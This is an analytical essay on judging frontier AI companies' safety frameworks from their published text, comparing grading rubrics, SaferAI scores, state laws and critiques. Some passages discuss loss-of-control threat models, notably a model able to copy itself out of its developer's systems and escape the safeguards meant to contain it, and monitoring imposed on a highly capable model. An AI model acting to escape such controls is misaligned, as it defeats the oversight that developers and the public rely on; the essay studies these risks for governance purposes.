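# Can frontier AI safety frameworks be judged well before they are tested in use?

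## What a frontier AI safety framework is, and what judging one early means

A frontier AI safety framework is a company's published policy for identifying, measuring and limiting catastrophic risks from its most capable AI models. These risks are chiefly help with biological or chemical weapons, large-scale cyberattacks and the loss of human control over an AI system. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI the Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind the Frontier Safety Framework. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes their common aim as keeping the risks of developing and deploying such systems at an acceptable level. No universal standard defines "acceptable", so each company sets its own level.

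Much of a framework concerns models that do not exist yet. The company writes down how it will recognize a dangerous model and what it will do about it. Outsiders have begun to grade these documents. Alaga and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) proposed a grading tool, a fixed list of criteria with a scale, and in 2025 the nonprofit SaferAI scored twelve frameworks with a different tool. Anyone who grades a framework is judging decisions that nobody has made yet and, in some cases, safeguards that nobody has built yet.

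### What the documents contain

Alaga and colleagues divide a typical framework into four parts. In risk identification, the company works out how a model could contribute to a catastrophe and sets thresholds, which are levels of capability or risk that require a stated response. In risk assessment, the company tests how close a model is to a threshold. Mitigation covers safeguards, such as security against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that hold what it has learned) or filters against misuse. Governance covers who decides, who checks, and how the company may change the framework.

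The threshold for chemical and biological weapons in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on July 8, shows how the parts of a framework fit together. A model reaches the threshold if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to obtain and deploy weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. The policy gives an undergraduate science degree as an example of a basic background. For models that reach the threshold, Anthropic promises to "maintain or improve on our ASL-3 protections", where ASL stands for AI Safety Level, the company's older name for a tier of safeguards. These protections include classifiers that guard against dangerous uses, access controls for trusted users exempt from those classifiers, rewards for people who find ways around the safeguards, and security controls. The company may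 change the specifics as long as the measures stay equally robust.

Alongside this plan, Anthropic sets out a more demanding standard for the whole industry. A developer at this threshold should make a strong argument that neither use of its product nor theft of its model weights will make individuals or small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects to meet that standard but doesn't guarantee it, and it declines to promise that it will follow the industry-wide recommendations whatever its competitors do. A grader therefore has to distinguish the company's own plan from its recommendations for the industry.

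Google DeepMind leaves more open in version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). The company explains that it cannot always anticipate which measures will suit models beyond the current frontier, and that it may choose the specific safeguards only when a model reaches the threshold. This is sensible when the threat is unknown, but anyone judging the framework early may be grading a procedure for choosing safeguards rather than the safeguards themselves.

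The frameworks differ in what they cover. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared twelve of them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). All twelve include safeguards for released models and some form of accountability. Nine include capability thresholds, nine include conditions for halting a release, and eight include conditions for halting development. Only seven include a commitment to draw out a model's full capabilities during testing, without which a dangerous model can look safe. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compares five of the longest-standing frameworks with international standards for risk management. It finds that companies often don't state explicitly what they mean by risk, why they chose a given threshold, or how a test result translates into the likelihood and severity of harm. Without those explanations,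 a reader has little basis for judging whether a threshold is in the right place.

### From one company to twelve

METR introduced the idea of a frontier AI safety framework in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, that first version paired levels of capability with the safeguards each level would need, and Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. OpenAI followed in December 2023, Google DeepMind in May 2024, and Magic, a smaller AI developer, in July 2024.

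The AI Seoul Summit of May 2024 turned a practice of a few firms into an industry norm. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments there and promised to publish frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Four more joined later. As of December 2025, METR counted twelve companies with a published framework: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. METR's index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, also lists six signatories that had published no such framework, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. IBM had instead summarized its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for on-device AI.

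Developers can revise a framework after publishing it. Anthropic issued nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, and Google DeepMind issued four between May 2024 and April 2026. A grade therefore applies only to the version assessed, and it can go out of date before any dangerous model appears.

### Legal duties

Lawmakers have since built on these voluntary documents, so their wording now has consequences beyond reputation.

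The European Union's AI Act puts duties on providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) explains that a provider can demonstrate compliance by signing the Act's Code of Practice. Signatories must then give the EU AI Office a framework that meets specified criteria. Among the substantive criteria, Measure 4.1 requires a company to define measurable risk tiers in terms of model capabilities, including at least one tier that its model has not yet reached. Under the timetable in the Act as adopted, the providers' duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission's power to fine them began in August 2026.

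California's Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since January 1, 2026. It requires large developers to write, publish, implement and comply with a framework, and to review it at least once a year (Morrison Foerster, *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53*, 2025). A developer is large if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million, and the law covers only models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations (Mayer Brown, 2025). The state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation, including when a company fails to follow its own framework.

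New York's law resembles California's but is not yet in force. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a large developer to describe in detail how it handles ten matters, including thresholds, safeguards, the use of third parties, the security of unreleased model weights, and risks from the company's internal use of its models. A company that materially changes its framework must publish the new text and a justification within thirty days. As in California, a company that breaks its own framework violates the law. Penalties run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Both state laws face some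 political risk because a federal executive order of December 11, 2025 directs agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", as Davis Wright Tremaine reported in *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

Neither state prescribes how low a threshold or how strong a safeguard must be. The company decides, and the law then holds it to its decision. This gives companies some reason to write vague commitments, since a promise to halt a release under named conditions is easier to break, and to prove broken, than a promise to consider halting it. Stelling and colleagues add that the legal meaning of "violation" remains unclear in California. Carefully grading a framework's text could help by showing regulators how much the company has committed to do.

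Graders also have to choose the right document, because the one they grade may not be the one a regulator enforces. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework for California's SB 53 and the EU Code, while keeping the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach. Anthropic also handles SB 53's requirements in separate compliance documents.

### Tests in use and the three links

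Most of the time, a framework requires little sacrifice from the company that adopts it. It is tested in use when an event makes its commitments bind, such as a model reaching a threshold or an attacker targeting a safeguard. OpenAI announced such an event on August 7, 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*. After evaluating Astra, an unreleased model, the company could not rule out that it had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. A model is at that level if, for example, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards for Critical capabilities during development, not only before release, so the company paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent.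 On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model met the threshold.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the overhead of the new monitoring under these commitments at about 20% of compute and reported that OpenAI was by then rewriting the framework itself.

A framework's protective value is the amount of harm it prevents compared with not having it. A commitment prevents harm in a test only if it is still in force when the test comes, the company follows it (adherence), and its measures work when followed.

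Some invented figures show how the links combine. Suppose a commitment has a 0.7 chance of still being in force when a dangerous capability arrives. If it is in force, the company follows it with probability 0.8, and if the company follows it, the measures work with probability 0.6. The chance that the commitment delivers its protection is then

0.7 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.34,

or about one in three, although every single link is more likely to hold than to fail. Because each figure assumes that the links before it have held, the multiplication does not require the links to be independent.

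If the company improves its planned safeguards enough to raise the last figure to 0.9, the result is 0.50. Even perfect safeguards would raise it only to 0.56, because the commitment would still have to stay in force and the company would still have to follow it. A grader who looks only at safeguards can also rank two companies in the wrong order. A company with excellent safeguards (0.9), but a 0.6 chance of keeping the commitment in force and a 0.5 chance of following it, ends at 0.27. A rival with mediocre safeguards (0.6) and a 0.9 chance of each ends at 0.49.

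This arithmetic is a simplification, because safeguards can work in part and a company that drops one commitment may keep the rest. The product also doesn't measure how much protection the framework adds, because the company might have taken the same precautions without it.

Text-only grading, which means scoring a framework from the published document alone, is mainly useful for judging whether the measures would work. An expert can read the thresholds, tests and safeguards and judge whether they would plausibly contain the risk if the company carried them out. In their criteria, Alaga and colleagues likewise assess effectiveness on the assumption that the company adheres to the framework, and treat the likelihood of adherence separately. Even with that assumption, an expert can only partly judge effectiveness from the text, because attackers adapt and companies may defer the choice of safeguards.

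The text contains hints about the other two links. Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. A reader learns from this who could withdraw a commitment, but not how those people would act under commercial pressure. Anthropic also commits to commissioning a third-party review of its compliance about once a year, though the review covers procedure and not outcomes.

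Reading a framework does not show whether a company follows it. Looking back on the first year of its policy, Anthropic (2026) listed several lapses, which it judged to pose minimal risk. It had finished one round of evaluations three days late, and some evaluations had lacked basic techniques for drawing out what a model can do. Outsiders could have learned of these lapses only through the company's own disclosure or an inspection, meaning an assessment with access to staff, records or systems.

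### Agreement, accuracy and prediction

Three terms from the study of measurement help clarify what a grade can be good for. Reliability is how far different graders give the same document the same score. Researchers often express it as an intraclass correlation, where 1 means perfect agreement and values near 0 mean almost none. Alaga and colleagues expect problems with reliability because many of their criteria are hard to measure objectively and could yield inconsistent scores.

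Validity is the extent to which a score measures what its makers intend it to measure, and graders can agree on a score that isn't valid. If ten graders counted how often the word "safeguard" appears in each of the twelve frameworks, they would agree almost perfectly, but their ranking would be worthless as a guide to protection. Serious grading tools are much better than a word count, but they can have a milder form of the same problem. Graders will readily agree on whether a company has named an executive responsible for its framework, but much less on whether that executive would stop a profitable launch, which matters more. Someone who designs a tool for high agreement therefore has a reason to fill it with questions about named officers and published schedules.

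Disagreement between graders limits the validity of their grades. In classical test theory, the correlation between a score and any outcome cannot exceed the square root of the score's reliability. If the grades had a reliability of 0.5, their correlation with the protection the frameworks later provide could be at most about 0.71, even if the grading were well conceived.

Predictive validity is the extent to which a score given now matches a result measured later. For a framework, the later result is what happens when it is tested in use, which depends on all three links. A grade based only on the text could therefore be a valid measure of the document, accurately judging the planned safeguards, and still predict protection badly if the company later rewrote the commitment or failed to keep it.

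## The case for grading the written text

The main argument for grading the text alone is that a careful reader can find some defects as soon as a company publishes its framework, long before a dangerous model exists. Supporters accept that a company may later rewrite a good framework or ignore it. But if the planned safeguards would fail even when everyone follows the plan, outsiders can find that out while the company still has time to fix it.

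### Gaps that show on paper

Two early examples come from *Scaling AI Safely*, the Federation of American Scientists' 2024 response to a consultation by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, in which Titus examined the first frameworks of OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI had promised that if a model reached its "Critical" level, or seemed likely to, the company would have enough safeguards in place to reduce the remaining risk to "High". One sign of the Critical level was that a model could copy itself out of the company's systems despite existing security. Titus pointed out that such a model could also escape OpenAI's other safeguards, and argued that the company should not train or keep a model that comes close to this point. OpenAI's promise also covered models that were only forecast to reach that level, which softens the criticism, but the plan still relied on safeguards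 that such a model might escape.

Anthropic's next safety level covered models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. The planned security would make theft by criminals and other non-state attackers unlikely, but a government willing to spend a significant amount could still steal the model. Titus argued that if access to the model is that dangerous, the security should keep governments out too. Titus found both problems without inside access, by comparing each threshold with its safeguard.

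The grading sheets in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) also let readers compare how companies define severe harm. For OpenAI, harm is severe if thousands of people die or are gravely injured, or if the economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. xAI sets the threshold at more than one hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage. Google DeepMind distinguishes severe harm from significant harm without putting a number on either. So OpenAI's thresholds are at least ten times higher than xAI's, and Google DeepMind's definition can't be compared with either. None of the three definitions includes a probability. Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI scored twelve frameworks and found no company that expressed the risk it would accept as a combination of severity and likelihood.

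Missing commitments are even easier to identify in the text. None of the twelve companies scored above 10% for planning to look for risks outside the categories it already tracks, such as weapons and cyberattacks. A company may look for such risks anyway, but then its framework adds no protection on this point. Because the company has made no commitment to look, it could stop at any time, and California's Attorney General could not penalize it for a breach.

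Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company with strong internal practices and a brief document can score below one with weaker practices that it describes well. They reply that they chose practices companies ought to document publicly, so omitting one is itself a failing. That standard is reasonable for judging a public promise but poor for estimating how careful a company is.

Repeated grading also exposes changes between versions. Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework named three internal councils with a role in governance, but version 3.0 referred only to an "appropriate governance function". In the threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, version 2.0 gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example, while version 3.0 compared progress only with "historical rates". xAI committed in February 2025 to having outside experts test its safeguards, and dropped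 the commitment in August. Stelling and colleagues lowered both companies' scores. They found no clear justification for the edits and could not tell whether anything had changed inside the companies. Google DeepMind has since moved to version 3.1, but the Future of Life Institute still found it unclear which internal body could halt a release independently of the company's executives.

### What comparison shows to be feasible

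When one company has made a commitment, its rivals can borrow the text and will find it harder to argue that the commitment is impractical. Naver, a South Korean internet company, promises to test its models every three months or whenever their performance increases sixfold. Seven of the twelve companies scored 10% or less on setting a testing schedule. G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, has a formal committee of executives that decides on AI risk, and no other company scored above 25% for having one. Amazon describes its security measures over nearly three pages, including the encryption standards it uses, while xAI and Naver scored zero on the same subject.

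For 24 of the 65 criteria, Stelling and colleagues found the best answer outside the five companies they count as leading in capability, which are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta. They suggest that the leaders may have something to learn from the others, or that companies further from the frontier may face less pressure to carry out what they write. The second explanation limits what such comparisons prove. A company whose models are nowhere near a threshold gives up very little by promising to halt development there. Its promise shows that a company can write such a commitment, but a rival that expects to reach the threshold next year may reasonably want more evidence than that. This is less of a problem for measures that take the same effort at any level of capability, such as a testing schedule or a risk committee.

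Supporters also expect public grades to put pressure on companies, but the evidence for this is thin. Stelling and colleagues cite four works for the claim that companies respond to public evaluation, none of which is about AI companies. Two concern the effect of a company's social reputation on recruitment, and one concerns naming and shaming corporate offenders. The fourth, a study of contraceptive use among Nigerian adolescents, was apparently cited by mistake.

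Another argument for grading the text, which doesn't depend on reputation, is that regulators need to be able to read frameworks well. The EU AI Office already receives them from companies that signed the Code of Practice, and officials in California already have to decide whether a company has followed its own. In industries such as aviation, regulators and companies built up much of this skill by studying accidents. Stelling and colleagues argue that frontier AI may not allow this, because some of the possible harms are irreversible or global and because capabilities can improve faster than safeguards. Without practice at judging whether a safeguard matches its threshold, an official would have to learn during an emergency, with the company as the main source of advice.

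Grading gives officials relevant practice because the criteria overlap with the law. The Future of Life Institute lists indicators in its grading sheets next to the matching provisions of the EU Code, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. A regulator who has graded a dozen frameworks will know, for example, that companies can define thresholds by number of deaths, and can ask why a company has not done so.

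### The GovAI rubric

Alaga and colleagues designed their 2024 rubric so that governments, academics and civil society groups could judge frameworks on a common basis. It has seven criteria and 21 indicators that make them concrete. Graders give a framework a letter on each criterion, from A for the gold standard to F for substandard.

Two of the criteria, credibility and robustness, concern whether following the framework would keep risk acceptable. Three others, feasibility, compliance, and empowerment, concern whether the company is likely to follow it. Empowerment means that the people in charge of the framework have the resources and independence to carry it out. The last two, transparency and external scrutiny, concern whether outsiders can check any of this.

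How much a grader can do with the published document varies a good deal from one indicator to the next.

| What the grader needs | Indicators |
|---|---|
| The published text | Causal pathways from commitments to lower risk; safety margins; redundancies; revisions; ownership; clarity; comprehensiveness; rationale |
| The text and outside expertise or research | Empirical evidence; expert opinion; difficulty of the commitments |
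| The text for the promise, inside knowledge for the performance | Stress testing; resource commitment; monitoring; oversight; expert review; audit |
| Mainly inside knowledge | Competence of the developer; incentives; access to resources; autonomy |

A framework's text shows whether the company has left a safety margin by setting its threshold below the point where a model becomes dangerous, to allow for errors in testing. The framework may also give a safety team the right to make decisions independently, but only people who have watched that team disagree with management know whether it can actually do so. Monitoring can be judged partly from the text, which shows what the company intends to monitor, but a reader needs the company's records to check whether it did.

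On this sorting, outsiders can judge eleven of the 21 indicators reasonably well. Of the seven indicators for whether the framework would work, only stress testing needs inside knowledge, compared with seven of the nine for whether the company will follow it. A grader who reads only the text can therefore give a meaningful grade for credibility or transparency, but a grade for empowerment would be close to a guess. If the grader then averages the grades, that guess gets as much weight as any other grade.

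Alaga and colleagues suggest three ways of applying the rubric. The simplest is a survey, in which experts grade a framework separately and someone combines the results. In a Delphi study, experts grade it, see one another's grades and reasons, and grade it again, usually over several rounds. The third is an audit, in which graders get access to the company. A Delphi study can correct misreadings that a survey would leave in, but outsiders can't learn whether a safety team has real autonomy by discussing it. Grading the lower half of the table requires information that only an audit provides.

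The 2024 paper proposed the rubric but did not grade any company with it. No grades under it appear to have been published since, and Stelling and colleagues still listed it in March 2026 among proposals awaiting application. They expect frameworks that do well on their own criteria to do well on the rubric too, but nobody has checked. Checking would take fairly little work, and it would be useful because two tools meant to measure the same quality should produce similar rankings.

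The Future of Life Institute's panel of seven experts comes closest to using the survey method in practice, although it uses SaferAI's indicators and evidence instead of the GovAI rubric. Panel members graded the areas that matched their expertise and chose how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades. For safety frameworks, Anthropic received a B-, OpenAI a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The panel also gave a D- to Alibaba Cloud and to Z.ai, neither of which has published a framework. The institute says these two grades largely reflect China's regulatory environment, so they are not judgments of a company's text.

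Titus proposed a simpler set of criteria. A framework should:

1. cover the full range of catastrophic risks, including ones not yet known;
2. state the company's acceptable level of risk in terms of likelihood and severity;
3. define its thresholds clearly, and with numbers where possible;
4. describe its testing procedures in detail;
5. commit in advance to specific safeguards for each threshold;
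6. choose safeguards that would actually address the risk;
7. set up governance that makes the company keep its commitments;
8. provide for regular updates;
9. make most test results and methods public for models above the lowest risk level.

Titus applied all nine criteria to the two frameworks then available, in prose and without scores, so Stelling and colleagues are not quite right to say that these criteria, too, were proposed without being applied. Neither framework met most of the criteria. Titus judged both better than no framework, but found their thresholds too vague and their safeguards not cautious enough. Titus called the sixth criterion perhaps the most important and the hardest to evaluate, because no empirical studies had shown which safeguards prevent catastrophic risks from AI. It also produced the most telling criticisms, including the one about a model that can copy itself.

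Titus was wary of pushing for numbers everywhere. If companies can satisfy a grader by filling in boxes, they may keep doing so after the boxes become obsolete, and stop using their judgment about when a model is dangerous.

### SaferAI's scores

The study by Stelling and colleagues is the most detailed text-only grading so far, and the figures here come from its March 2026 version. It uses 65 weighted criteria derived from earlier SaferAI work, which adapts risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation to frontier AI. The criteria fall into four dimensions. Risk identification covers how a company finds and models risks. Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk the company will accept and where it sets its thresholds. Risk treatment covers safeguards and the monitoring of models and safeguards over time. Risk governance covers who decides, who challenges the decision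 and who checks.

SaferAI's earlier edition, in 2024, scored everything a company published, including research papers and reports on individual models. The new study covers only the frameworks. A research paper may describe something a company did once, whereas a framework commits the company to keep doing it. The narrower scope also stops large companies from gaining points just because they publish more.

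Each criterion has a checklist and a seven-step scale: 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. A company gets 0% if it doesn't mention the subject, 10% if it barely acknowledges it, 50% for a structured approach with important gaps, and 100% for the highest possible standard. The steps are smaller at the two ends because the researchers wanted to separate silence from a passing mention. Firm commitments earn more than discretionary ones. For testing frequency, Anthropic scored 100% because it specified a time interval and an increase in computing power that would trigger new tests, while OpenAI scored 0%. The researchers scored twelve companies on 65 criteria and published a rationale for each of the 780 scores.

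The individual scores combine through weighted averages. Anthropic scored 37.5% for covering known risks, 0% for looking for unknown ones and 28.5% for modeling how risks lead to harm. These parts carry 40%, 20% and 40% of the weight in risk identification, so its score for that dimension is

0.4 × 37.5 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.4 × 28.5 = 26.4,

which the study rounds to 26%. The four dimensions then count equally. For Anthropic the overall score is

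(26 + 21 + 41 + 49) / 4 = 34.25,

or 34%, the highest of the twelve.

| Company | Identification | Analysis and evaluation | Treatment | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 11% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 24% | 18% |
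| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 22% | 18% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 17% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |

The median score is 18%. The scores are low, but the researchers deliberately chose an aspirational benchmark, containing practices that industries such as nuclear power had decades to develop. A score of 34% therefore measures how far a framework is from that benchmark, not its chance of avoiding a disaster.

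G42's third place needs a caveat, because SaferAI helped write G42's framework, as the researchers disclose. Some of the scores are also dated. The study assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025, but GovAI reports that Anthropic released a substantially different version 3.0 on February 24, 2026. The Future of Life Institute reports that SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026.

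The researchers also calculated what a company would score if it adopted the best answer any of the twelve gave on each criterion. This "peer ceiling" is 51%, almost three times the median, and is their main evidence that companies could do much better without inventing anything. It is the average of the ceilings for identification (47%), analysis and evaluation (28%), treatment (54%) and governance (75%).

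The 28% ceiling for analysis and evaluation looks too low. It is OpenAI's own score, but a ceiling that combines the best answers from different companies should be higher than any one company's score. The study's appendix gives ceilings of 23% for setting a tolerable level of risk and 48% for putting it into practice. With the study's weights of 35% and 65%, these combine to about 39%, which raises the overall ceiling to about 54%. This correction slightly strengthens the researchers' claim that companies could improve by copying one another. However, it weakens their suggestion that scores for analysis are low because good methods may not exist yet. They based that suggestion on a gap of only 11 percentage points between the median and the ceiling, and the corrected gap is about 22.

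### How far the ranking depends on the weights

Giving the four dimensions equal weight is a choice, and someone else could reasonably make a different one. Safeguards are what stop an attacker, so a grader might count risk treatment twice. The scores of Google DeepMind and Meta would then be

Google DeepMind: (22 + 21 + 2 × 27 + 11) / 5 = 21.6

Meta: (23 + 27 + 2 × 20 + 15) / 5 = 21.0

This reverses the published order, in which Meta leads by 21% to 20%, though neither framework has changed. The reversal depends on the choice of scores, because the study's appendix lists slightly different ones for the same companies, and with those Meta stays ahead by 21.6 to 21.2. Google DeepMind overtakes Meta once risk treatment counts about 1.6 times as much as each other dimension on the main table's scores, or about 2.3 times as much on the appendix scores. The Future of Life Institute's panel placed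 Google DeepMind ahead.

First place is no more secure, because OpenAI moves ahead of Anthropic, by 33.0 to 32.6, if risk identification counts double. OpenAI also moves ahead if risk analysis counts double. These reversals hold on both sets of scores. All of these margins come from rounded figures and are less than one percentage point, so they are too small to justify choosing between companies ranked next to each other.

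The larger differences in total score remain when any single dimension counts double. Anthropic and OpenAI are still the top two, and Cohere is still last. The scores can therefore support a statement such as "OpenAI's framework is much more developed than Cohere's". For comparing Google DeepMind's framework with Meta's, the separate dimensions are more informative than the totals, because Google DeepMind is stronger on safeguards and Meta is stronger on analyzing risks.

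### Presence and quality

Stelling and colleagues, who produced these scores, raise the most serious objection to them. They say their criteria assess whether a framework describes a process, not whether the process is well designed. A company could define a threshold in the approved form but set it so high that a dangerous model would not reach it. It could also earn credit for outside audits and then hire auditors who lack expertise or independence. The researchers say their method would detect neither problem, and that finding such problems would require internal documents and data on how the safeguards perform.

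The seven-step scale helps a little, since a high mark requires a detailed description, not just a mention. But it still grades the writing, and a company can describe a weak safeguard at length.

Evidence of effectiveness makes up a small part of the total score. Under the study's weights, the four criteria that measure it most directly account for 8.25%. One, worth 3.25%, is whether the company justifies that its thresholds and safeguards together keep risk at a tolerable level. The others are whether it provides evidence that its security (1.75%), its protections against misuse (1.75%) and its protections against loss of control (1.5%) each meet their targets. A framework with no such evidence could in principle score almost 92%. In practice, no company scored above 50% on any of the four, and the highest score for showing that protections against misuse are sufficient was 25%.

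The researchers nevertheless suggest that closing the gap between the median and the peer ceiling could bring "a substantial safety improvement" if better frameworks go with lower risk, but they offer no data showing that they do. This condition matters because about two-fifths of the gap is in governance, so a company could gain many of the missing points by appointing a risk officer, setting up a committee and describing its internal audits. Such measures have a long history in banking and aviation and may well help, but the study doesn't measure whether they do.

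Supporters of text-only grading can answer part of this objection. Low scores are more informative than high ones, because a company that has written nothing about securing its models has given outsiders nothing to rely on, while a company that has written three good pages may not follow them. Graders can also judge quality more directly than SaferAI's criteria require. Using only the published documents, Titus asked whether a model at OpenAI's Critical level would still be inside the safeguards meant to contain it. A grader who only checked that a threshold existed and had a safeguard attached would have given OpenAI credit for both.

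## The case that the text says little about protection

Skeptics of text-only grading argue that companies word their frameworks to keep the important decisions open, that nobody yet knows which safeguards would be enough, and that organizations write policies partly to show others they have them. A reader can accept any one of these complaints without the others.

### Discretion at the point of decision

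A framework matters most when following it would mean delaying or stopping something profitable. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies write that they "may consider" a pause in such cases or will act "as appropriate". Nine of the twelve companies scored at least 50% for having a defined procedure for deciding whether to go ahead with a model, so a reader can often learn who decides and at what stage, but the outcome is much harder to predict. OpenAI's leadership makes all final decisions, including whether to accept the risk that remains after safeguards. In the 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision.

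Several companies also measure their own risk against what competitors have done. Meta's threshold applies only to a model that would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, so a model that matches a rival's dangerous ability might not reach it. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework let the company justify a release on the grounds that its model added little to the risk from competitors' models. Anthropic's 2025 version let the company lower its required safeguards if a competitor lacked equivalent ones, though Anthropic promised in that case to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government for regulation.

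These clauses are meant to help a careful company whose competitors go ahead with weaker safeguards. Stelling and colleagues note that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has warned that fixed thresholds could put such a company at a disadvantage. But small increases in risk add up across companies. In an invented example, five companies each allow themselves to release a model if it adds no more than 0.25 percentage points to the yearly chance of a catastrophe, given what is already on the market. If each model adds 0.2 points, all five pass and the yearly chance rises by a full percentage point. A grader could read any one of the five frameworks closely without learning of that total increase.

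Like Google DeepMind, Anthropic promises to develop safeguards later instead of naming them now. It said it would develop plans for auditing its security program but did not commit to a specific protocol.

### What OpenAI's framework allows

Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, examined how binding each provision is in the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework. They used a method from the study of affordances, which are the things an object makes possible for its users. The method labels each provision as request, demand, encourage, discourage, refuse or allow, and only "demand" and "refuse" describe provisions that people cannot bypass. A locked door would be labelled "refuse", for example, and a sign asking visitors to knock "request".

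The researchers considered three decision-makers separately, because the same clause can bind one person and free another. The three were the chief executive (or someone the chief executive designates), the Safety Advisory Group (company leaders who recommend safeguards), and the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board.

| Provision | Decision-maker | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The group can recommend safeguards when a model reaches the High or Critical level | Safety Advisory Group | Requests recommendations |
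| Leadership can approve or reject the recommendations | Chief executive | Allows rejection |
| Leadership can decide without the group's participation | Safety Advisory Group | Refuses any power to block |
| The committee oversees leadership's decisions | Board committee | Requests oversight |

Coggins and colleagues also compared the framework's scope with the MIT AI Risk Repository, which sorts risks described in the research literature into 24 categories. They found that OpenAI requests some evaluation in three categories, requests some research in another three, and only allows evaluation in the remaining 18. They concluded that the framework requires no evaluation of any risk and guarantees no safeguard.

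That conclusion follows partly from the method. The researchers reason that the framework cannot demand anything because it is "materially nothing more than a PDF file". By that standard no published policy could demand anything, even one full of unconditional promises. Their finding that OpenAI "encourages" the release of models with Medium capabilities is also weak, because it rests on a passage in which OpenAI dropped the labels "low" and "medium" because they had played no operational role. In the paper's own vocabulary, that looks more like allowing release than encouraging it. The count of categories penalizes a policy on catastrophic risk for leaving out subjects such as unequal performance across groups, and the researchers acknowledge that OpenAI tests for fairness and bias elsewhere.

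Their analysis of the chief executive's powers is the most useful part, because it comes directly from the wording and has legal consequences. A law like California's can penalize a company for breaking its framework, but an executive doesn't break the framework by overruling the safety advisers if a clause permits it. Still, an analysis of permissions shows only the least a company has promised, and the company may do much more. OpenAI, for example, restricted its internal work with Astra in August 2026 though nothing compelled it to.

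### Safeguards of unknown strength

Firmer wording would not satisfy Collman, Rogero and Brewer, who wrote *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* for a series of signed opinions at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned of human extinction from AI. They expect disaster if anyone builds artificial superintelligence with the current level of understanding, but they argue that readers who are less worried should find the same faults in the frameworks.

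They reviewed five frameworks dating from December 2023 to March 2025, by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. In their view, a company managing this kind of risk should estimate how likely it is to fail to anticipate a dangerous capability, to miss it in testing, and to lack an adequate safeguard against it. The company should then state how much risk remains and how much it will accept. None of the five frameworks described a process for estimating these probabilities.

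The first problem is that a framework can miss dangers, because the companies build their thresholds around harms they can foresee. Google DeepMind worked from the "main foreseeable paths" to severe harm, and Meta considered only scenarios that it could trace causally and simulate. When a technology is new, failing to find a path to harm is only weak evidence that none exists. Collman and colleagues add that capabilities tend to rise together. A model that crosses a listed threshold may therefore also have become dangerous in a way the company didn't foresee, and the safeguards for the known danger may not cover the unknown one.

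Anthropic went further than the others and promised a compelling case that no threat it had left unevaluated posed a substantial risk. The critics reply that this covers each threat separately and not all of them together. The difference can be large. If there were 50 unexamined threats, each with an independent 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe, none would look substantial, but the chance of at least one catastrophe would be

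1 − 0.999^50 = 0.049,

or about 5%.

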